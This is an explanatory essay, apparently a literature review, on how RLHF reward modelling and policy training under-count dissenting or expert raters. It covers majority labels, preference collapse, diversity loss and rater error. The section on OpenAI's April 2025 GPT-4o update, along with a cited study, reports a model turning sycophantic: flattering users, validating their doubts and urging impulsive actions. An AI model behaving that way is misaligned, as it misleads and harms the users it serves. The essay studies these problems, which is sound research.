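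The paper's main example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of users gain 10 units of benefit from the information and the other 80% lose 1 unit because it distracts them. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of users vote against it, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention it.

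Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using comparisons alone can always rank answers by their average value. In the example above, if low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, the average would fall to −0.4, but nobody's vote would change. Any such method would therefore produce the same ranking in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Recording who cast each vote wouldn't solve this if everyone always picked the answer they valued more, because the votes still wouldn't show how much more they valued it.

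This complaint has limits. When hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every answer, the fitted ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A reward model that took into account how strongly people feel would help the students who need the grant, but also any small group that strongly wanted something harmful.

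### A different winner under majority labels

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with a majority label, the fit follows the Copeland rule instead of Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks each answer by how many others it defeats. In the three-answer case, A defeats both B and C, B defeats only C, and C defeats neither. A, the reassurance, now comes first, so keeping only majority labels reverses the result.

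Xiao and colleagues consider this an improvement. An answer that beats every other answer head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and many theorists think a good voting rule should always put it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that Borda count sometimes fails to. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest majority labels when a developer has several raters per comparison. For the 40% who ranked the reassurance last, majority labels remove the one feature of the fit that helped them. That loss may be fair if the raters have authority over the assistant's behaviour, but if their role is to supply evidence about a drug interaction, a rule that follows majorities more faithfully has no obvious advantage.

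Many developers pay for only one rater per comparison. Xiao and colleagues show that, because every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, the two rules coincide and an answer that wins all its recorded comparisons will come first. They suggest this partly explains why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many standard tests for voting rules.

However, a single recorded vote need not reflect what most raters think. Suppose a different rater, drawn at random, judges each of the three pairs. The reassurance wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and the warning wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the votes form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so all three answers get equal scores. A large reward model trains on many similar questions and probably learns roughly the average of these outcomes, which would move its scores closer to those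 of Borda count.

Neither theorem describes a real reward model exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. A real reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen.

### Divided comparisons in real datasets

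*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how reward models score new comparisons on which raters disagree. It used two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, with four raters for each. The other dataset has the 12,000 comparisons behind HelpSteer2, including the disputed ones that NVIDIA had left out, with three to five raters for each.

They called a comparison diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. On this definition, 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers read 100 diverging examples from each dataset to draw up a list of causes, then labelled 50 new examples from each. One comparison could have several causes:

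| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
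| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects people's different tastes and readings, and that treating it as random noise is a mistake. But they inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the raters, and their agreement with one another about the causes was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The last row is closest to the drug case, since some raters may notice an error that others miss. It covers between a seventh and a quarter of the sample, so dissent based on better knowledge could be fairly common, even though disagreements about length are more common.

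The team then trained Bradley–Terry reward models, all built on the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some trained on majority labels and others on every vote as a separate example. On 500 new comparisons from each dataset, the researchers noted which answer the reward model scored higher and calculated the probability, according to the model, that a rater would prefer that answer. The averages for MultiPref were:

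| New comparisons | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Raters' preferences diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The model trained on majority labels favored one answer as strongly when evaluators disagreed as when they agreed. It favored one answer less strongly on ties, so it had learned to identify answers that are about equally good, but not pairs that people would disagree about.

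Training on all votes reduced the model's confidence by almost the same amount on agreed and divided comparisons, leaving them only 0.006 apart. In the calculation for the ten votes, keeping every vote preserved the split because the score gap could be fitted to that one comparison alone. On a new comparison, however, the model has to predict the gap from the text, and it can predict a small one only if something in the text indicates that raters will disagree. The all-votes model seems to have learned that raters disagree fairly often, but not how to tell which comparisons will divide them.

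Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap indicates that raters were sharply divided. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided comparison has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The majority-label model scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, while the all-votes model scored 0.438 and 0.489. A developer who used small score gaps to find contested answers would therefore do slightly worse than by guessing.

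These results show that an ordinary reward model's scores for new answers give little indication of dissent. They don't show how often the minority's choice lost, because the researchers measured the model's confidence in whichever answer it scored higher. A two-to-two split among four raters also has no minority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two of the four raters on each MultiPref comparison were crowd workers and two were experts who had passed a screening test, and that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. The splits in MultiPref are therefore not mainly between experts and crowd workers.

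### Losing answers that raters would have accepted

A rater who has to choose between two answers may be happy with both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested how often this happens with 20 participants in Malaysia. The 107 questions drew on Malaysian online discussions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each question, marking each of three answers as acceptable or not and giving a short reason.

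On 79% of the questions, at least two answers each had approval from two or more participants. A system that kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded the others. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate norms, and two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business communication.

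Keeping only winners also changed which kind of answer appeared most popular. The answers in position A won on 57 questions, those in B on 36 and those in C on 14. But B had the most total approvals, with 220, compared with 212 for A and 193 for C. Some of A's lead in wins may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the 107 questions had no single winner.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants approved of answers. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgement had been an independent random draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers had coherent support, but Chua and colleagues present only a handful, as illustrations.

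The study is still relevant to interpreting a dissenting vote. In the usual format, a rater who slightly prefers B and a rater who finds A unacceptable each cast one vote for B. Some minorities in preference data may be content with the winning answer, while others object to it strongly, as the pharmacists do. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study doesn't show how much of either kind of dissent a fitted model would keep. They also don't claim that 20 people represent Malaysia.

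### When the scores contradict a recorded choice

A reward model can learn a pattern from other people's choices that leads it to score the answer a rater rejected above the one they chose, even when theirs is the only vote on that comparison. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured how often this happened with an open-source reward model. They used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, which was part of the model's training data.

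On 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave a higher score to the answer that the rater had rejected, compared with 43% for an earlier version that had not trained on this dataset. Training therefore brought the model closer to the raters overall, but the model kept favoring the rejected answer on 18% of the pairs and began favoring it on another 8%. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance". A model with one set of parameters can produce the same result simply by fitting many inconsistent choices at once, so the result need not involve the opposition that the name suggests.

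The researchers also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the rater both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the rater both times. Revel and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch to noisy labels, which is plausible because two separately trained models often reached the same verdict. But the models may also share a bias, such as one toward fluent and positive writing. In another test, rewriting answers in a more positive tone often increased the mismatch with raters.

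A rate of 26% isn't unusually high by the standards of human raters. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, although they were judging different material. The dataset has one choice per pair and doesn't identify who made it, so the 26% could include misclicks, unpopular tastes and corrections by someone who knew better. SEAL shows that a model may not follow the only vote on a comparison, but it can't show that the model departs from people's choices because they belong to a minority.

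Part of the conflict in this dataset has a known source. Raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, and the pooled reward model never received that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on each part and a third on both. They then tested how often each one preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick an assistant into misbehaving. They also measured how well each model predicted raters' choices about helpfulness:

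| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness judgements | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection that the harmlessness judgements had provided on their own. The two sets were about the same size, so the raters who judged harmlessness were not a minority.

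### Whose opinions the scores match

A reward model could also favour some groups' views across many subjects. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven open-source reward models with Americans' answers to 493 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. The comparison covered 60 groups, defined by features such as age, income, religion and politics. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential formula that underlies the Bradley–Terry model. A model's match with a group was 1 if these percentages equalled the shares of the group that chose each answer, and it fell as the difference grew.

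The seven models matched broadly the same groups better and worse, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. The correlation was higher within some categories, such as income (0.91) and political party (0.83), but only 0.3 within ethnicity and close to zero within US citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked above some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

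The overall match between models and people varied more across models than across groups. On PRISM, a separate dataset of opinions about chatbots' answers, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. Some of this range may come from converting scores into percentages, since a model whose scores are close together will give every opinion a similar share, whichever it ranks first. The order of the groups within a single model is probably more informative, because every group is compared with the same percentages.

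Elle's findings give people in the poorly matched groups reason for concern, since an assistant trained on any of these reward models might reproduce the same pattern. But the findings don't establish that those groups were outvoted during preference training. Elle had no record of how members of each group voted on the training comparisons, and the reward models were built from language models already trained on a great deal of opinionated text. A group can match poorly because its raters lost many votes, because few of its members were raters, or because the underlying language model already favored other views. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to train the same language model on the same comparisons twice, once with the group's votes and once without them.

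## How policy training turns a majority into near unanimity

In the drug case, the reward model scores the reassuring answer A 1.39 points above the warning B, which preserves the eight-to-two ratio of the vote. An assistant that gave the two answers in those proportions would warn one patient in five. Policy training usually aims for a far more lopsided split, because it makes even a modest lead in score produce a very large lead in probability.

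### The best policy under the penalty

Suppose the language model can give only A or B. Let π be the probability that the policy gives A, and ρ the probability that the reference model does. Policy training then tries to maximise

π·r(A) + (1−π)·r(B) − β·[ π log(π/ρ) + (1−π) log((1−π)/(1−ρ)) ]

The first two terms are the average score. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is zero when π equals ρ, and a small β makes moving away cheap. At the maximum, a slight change in π brings no further gain. Setting the slope to zero gives

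log(π/(1−π)) = log(ρ/(1−ρ)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

so training divides the score gap by β and adds it to the log-odds that the model started with. If the scores reproduce the raters' split, the gap is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the share preferring A, and therefore

odds of A over B = reference odds × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent formula for both RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimum. They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100.

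If the reference model is indifferent and β is 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1. The pharmacists had a fifth of the votes, but their warning would appear about once in a million answers. A 60/40 split becomes about 58 to 1. The table gives the probability of A for other splits, again with an indifferent reference model:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
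| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When β is 0.01, a small change in a near-even split can reverse which answer the policy favors. If two raters in a hundred switched to A, turning a 49/51 split into 51/49, the policy's probability of producing A would rise from 2% to 98%.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If a single set of scores fits those shares, the same calculation with β at 0.1 gives the higher minimum wage 99.996% of the answers. Even without a majority, an option with 40% of the votes and three rivals on 20% each would get 99.7%.

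The odds depend on the ratio of the score gap to β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A reward model trained on majority labels might put A ahead by 3 points instead of 1.39, which would raise the odds in A's favor to about 10 trillion to 1. In all these cases, training under-counts the dissenters without down-weighting any rater.

### What the starting model contributes

The reference odds multiply the result, so the minority's answer can remain common if the model strongly favoured it before policy training. Suppose the reference model prefers the warning B by 99 to 1, perhaps because the text it learned from contains many such warnings. With a 60/40 vote for A and β at 0.1, the odds of A are 58/99, so A appears in only about 37% of answers. But if the reference model favours A by 99 to 1, B appears about once in 5,700 answers with the same votes.

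But if the vote is 80/20, A still gets 99.99% of the answers when the reference model favours B by the same 99 to 1. For B's share of the answers to match its 20% of the vote, the reference model would have to favour B by 4⁹, or 262,144, to 1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related result for any behaviour that a reward model favours. The change in how often the behaviour occurs is proportional to ρ(1−ρ), which is largest when the starting model is undecided and close to zero when it is nearly certain. The paper concludes that training barely changes a model that is confident in its own knowledge, but how confident the model must be depends on the score gap and β. In the 60/40 example, A rose from 1% to 37% even though the model started with 99% confidence in B.

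How much the reference model helps a minority depends little on whether the minority is right. If the model learned the common misconception about the two tablets, it would add to the lay raters' lead. It could also preserve a prejudice that most raters reject.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They showed that it can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. At β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the reference model gives the answers equal probability, which real language models don't. Lowering β raises the probability of whichever answer most raters prefer. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical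 family doesn't remove the bias.

Xiao and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, on a public dataset of comparisons. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. The split was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Under these conditions, the reference model dominates the result.

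The researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. A language model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer answers are usually less probable. If each extra token has a one-in-two chance, an answer 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. This ratio is a poor measure of how much the model favors one opinion over another, because the model can express the same advice in many ways. A reference model could give one particular wording of a warning a probability near zero and still warn most patients. The experiment therefore shows that the formula's inputs are often extreme for pairs of texts, but it is weaker evidence that they are extreme for pairs of views.

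As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the best policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They proved that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, this penalty must be the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are. But without any pull from the reference model, this rewarded the model for producing nonsense. OPT's perplexity, which is generally lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. One sample answer from Llama repeated the word "thank" over and over.

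They then applied the new penalty only to text that was reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the language model's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, where 0 is a perfect match. In the Llama run, average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the answers were less varied by that measure even though the two models' preferences matched more closely. The researchers also divided the scores by β before calculating the reward model's preferences. The target therefore already included any sharpening from a small β, and the results mainly concern the bias from the reference model.

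Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Xiao and colleagues blame the pull of the reference model, and Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. But Raheja and Pochhi describe preference collapse as the result of training without that penalty, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximising the average score and that the penalty counteracts it. The formula supports this last account, because as β approaches zero, even a 51/49 split in favour of A leads the model to choose A every time. The penalty's critics still have a point about its design, since a developer can weaken the amplification only by tying the model more closely to the reference model's preferences.

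### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues proposed a way to adjust the two separately. The KL divergence combines the policy's entropy, H(π), with its cross-entropy, H(π, ρ), which is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The standard penalty gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

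average score + α·H(π) − β·H(π, ρ)

The best policy then satisfies

odds of A over B = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1−p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives back the standard method. Setting α to 1 stops the amplification, and a small β then leaves the reference model with only a mild influence. There is also a version that needs no separate reward model, with the following loss for each comparison:

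−log σ( α log[π(preferred)/π(rejected)] − β log[ρ(preferred)/ρ(rejected)] )

The table applies the formula for the odds with β fixed at 0.1:

| α | Probability of A: 80/20 vote, indifferent reference | Probability of A: 60/40 vote, reference favours B by 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.9999% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 43% |
| 1 | 80% | 49% |

In the first case, doubling α makes B about a thousand times more common, but B still appears in only about one in a thousand answers. This matters for interpreting the experiments because Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at values of α between the standard setting and 1.

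The experiments used Mistral-7B, a small open model, trained with SPL and with DPO. Raising the temperature of a DPO model makes its answers more varied by making each token more random, but high temperatures soon produce gibberish. SPL instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. On 60 statements from an online political quiz, SPL with α at twice β produced a wider range of stances than ordinary DPO and was more coherent than high-temperature DPO.

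These experiments measured variety but did not test whether a view held by 20% of raters appeared in 20% of answers, so only the proof supports the claim of proportional representation.

Variety also made some results worse, most visibly in mathematics. With a single attempt at easy school problems, SPL solved 24% and DPO 34%. On hard problems, where the model had 128 attempts and needed one correct answer, SPL did better, solving 58% to DPO's 49%. On medium problems, SPL solved 81% and DPO 85%. Raising α far enough also made ordinary conversation worse, though rarely nonsensical.

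### When amplifying the majority helps

Slocum and colleagues themselves offer a defence of amplification. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and earlier researchers attributed much of this to random error. Suppose everyone agrees on what makes a good answer, but each rater clicks the wrong one 20% of the time. A proportional assistant would give the worse answer in one reply out of five, while an assistant trained by the standard method would almost never give it. Xiao and colleagues add that reward models often overfit their training data, so β may partly correct scores that are on the wrong scale.

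The formula uses only the share of votes, so it removes a considered objection as thoroughly as an accidental click. In the drug case, the eight lay raters share a mistake, and amplification makes the model repeat it in nearly every answer. Matching the answers to the vote shares would be better, but it would still reassure four patients out of five. Xiao and colleagues ask for such matching only on prompts with no single correct answer, which would exclude the drug case.

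Proportional answers have a weakness on questions of taste as well. If 80% of users prefer A and 20% prefer B, an assistant that always gives A pleases 80% of users. One that gives A and B at random in those proportions pleases only 68%, because it often gives people the answer they don't prefer. The argument for proportionality is stronger when the aim is to show a range of opinions, or when the same people would otherwise never get the answer they prefer.

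### How far trained models follow the formula

The formula assumes that the network can represent any set of probabilities and that training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop training earlier. Xiao and colleagues say that OpenAI appears to have done this, and that early stopping reduces the bias without removing it because the training target is still biased.

Training can also miss the target in the other direction, by removing too much variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a toy language model that chooses each token based only on the previous one and is rewarded for valid outputs. Across eight random starting models, training with a weak penalty made nearly every output valid, but variety fell towards zero and the policy ended far from the theoretical target. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analysed training with no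 penalty in which every correct answer earns the same reward. In its idealised model, whichever correct answer starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability, so the others disappear even though they earn the same reward. That model leaves out several features of real training, including its limited number of steps.

Larger models show some signs of the predicted sharpening. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO made their model more overconfident on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

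The most detailed recent measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions, Think and Instruct, learned first from example answers, then from DPO, then from reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty. A third group went straight to RL. The table shows changes as a percentage of the original model's diversity:

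| Version | Example answers | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

RL without a penalty would, at its optimum, leave only the highest-scoring answers. The RL-only models kept 93% of their diversity on average, so training evidently stopped well short of that optimum. However, the average includes tasks such as story writing that most of these rewards didn't cover. On a set of school mathematics problems, which the rewards did cover, RL alone removed 37% of the original diversity from Instruct.

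Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on programming problems. PRISM is a dataset of opinions about chatbots' answers, so mistakes can't be separated from minority views by an answer key. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, but its answers still often contradicted one another, which could mean that several viewpoints survived or that the model was inconsistent.

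A developer could try to prevent the narrowing by raising β. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a much larger KL penalty in mathematical training and found that it delayed collapse. But accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method, which the paper attributes to the model staying too close to its starting point.

Staying close to the starting model also can't restore views that the starting model has already lost. DPO removed a sizeable share of Instruct's diversity, but Think lost most of its diversity before DPO, while learning to imitate answers written by two other language models. The reference model is normally copied after this imitation stage. If the warning about the two tablets rarely appeared in the example answers, the reference model would already give it a low probability before training on the pharmacists' votes began.

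## What happens when the dissenting rater is an expert

In the drug case, everyone can see that answer A sounds confident and says what the patient hopes to hear, but only someone who knows the two drugs can see that they interact. When most raters reward a quality that everyone can see, they can outvote the few who check for one that takes training to spot.

Whether a preference-trained model discounts dissenting experts depends on how the lay raters make their mistakes. Suppose a developer collects votes on many questions about medicines. Each question has one confident answer and one cautious answer, and the confident answer is correct half the time. Pharmacists cast 20% of the votes and pick the correct answer 95% of the time. The lay raters can't tell which answer is correct. If they choose each answer half the time, their votes split evenly and the pharmacists decide the result, so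 a confident but wrong answer gets only 41% of the votes. But if the lay raters choose the confident answer 70% of the time, it gets 75% of the votes when it is right and 57% when it is wrong.

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the second set of votes would give an answer 0.69 points for confidence and 0.41 for being correct. A confident wrong answer would therefore score 0.28 points higher than a cautious correct one. If the reference model were equally likely to give either answer and the penalty strength were 0.1, the assistant would give the confident wrong answer 94% of the time after policy training. Pharmacists would have to cast about 31% of the votes for the correct answer to score higher.

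This calculation assumes that the reward model can recognise the drug interaction in the text. If it can't, it learns only that raters chose the confident answer 66% of the time, and the pharmacists' votes don't raise the reward for correct answers.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well ordinary raters notice mistakes. In one experiment, crowd workers checked 900 texts, most written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

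The researchers then varied the tone of the models' answers. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals:

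| Tone | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated source: workers | Misstated source: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Workers reported fewer factual errors as the answers became more assertive, although the researchers found more. For assertive answers, the workers' rate was less than a tenth of the researchers'. Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict among several workers, so part of this gap may come from workers who noticed a mistake but were outvoted.

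The researchers' own figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers in each of five tones, which included simple and complex language. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers weren't specialists in the subjects of the answers, and the workers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But workers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. The experiment therefore compares quick checking with careful checking more than lay people with experts. Raters might miss fewer errors if developers paid them to spend more time.

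Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere at the same level of perceived quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models also differed in other ways.

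These models all date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Later studies of different tasks have also found that raters miss things better-informed people notice. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowd workers on supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. In another dataset, crowd workers found strong signs that the replier had understood the person's experience in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%.

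Better tools can narrow the gap between lay and expert raters on factual questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building large preference datasets, reports pairs of answers that people outside the subject couldn't easily judge. People who had no AI help with checking facts matched the project's verified labels less often than a process combining human guidance with language models, particularly on objective tasks. With such help, a rater who isn't a pharmacist might find the drug interaction.

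### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also overrule expert dissent after training, when it decides whether to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains what happened.

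OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresh information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

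Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and A/B tests, in which the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave also spent time talking to the model, and OpenAI relied on their judgement to catch problems that the other tests might miss. Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured it.

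OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of these subjective reports. It chose to launch, citing positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

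The A/B tests were a weak check on this update. OpenAI says that such tests use measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to earn more approval could do well in both training and the tests while becoming worse in ways that users didn't notice or mind. The A/B tests provided evidence about what users liked, whereas the testers judged whether the model behaved as its designers intended. In Coyne's terms, the testers were extending the designers' views.

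Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks and said hands-on testing should count for more in the final decision. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

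In this case, people at OpenAI knew about the testers' concerns, but the company's decision rule gave priority to users' approval. The testers' reports weren't votes in the training data, and OpenAI does not describe giving any tester a lower weight for disagreeing. The case also provides no evidence that the model learned to distrust dissenting evaluators, since its fault was agreeing too much with users and it played no part in judging the testers.

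The testers were right to worry, but one case can't show how often vague unease should stop a launch. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers objected or how often similar concerns about other updates had proved unfounded. A more specific objection would also have been easier to act on. If a tester had named sycophancy, OpenAI could have tested for it before deciding whether to launch, just as anyone can look up a drug interaction once a pharmacist has mentioned it.

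### When experts disagree with one another

A developer might respond by hiring only experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists assessed 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The models were responding to user messages that the researchers had written to cover risks such as suicide, delusions and eating disorders.

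The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy, the severity of potential harm and clarity about the limits of an AI.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement among three psychiatrists with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the responses. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and a value of at least 0.60 is good. For a single psychiatrist's scores, values ranged from 0.087 for clarity about an AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

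The researchers stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 points on responses about ADHD. The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed substantially on every subject.

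Interviews after the ratings suggested why the three psychiatrists disagreed. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided harm. Another cared most about whether a response would keep the person talking and lead them to seek help, so a safe but cold reply could fail. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI cannot know from a single message.

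These differences were clearest in the scores for stating an AI's limits. The psychiatrist who emphasised culture wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses had one, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. The psychiatrist who put safety first accepted responses that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist gave a 4 to 170 responses, and the other gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

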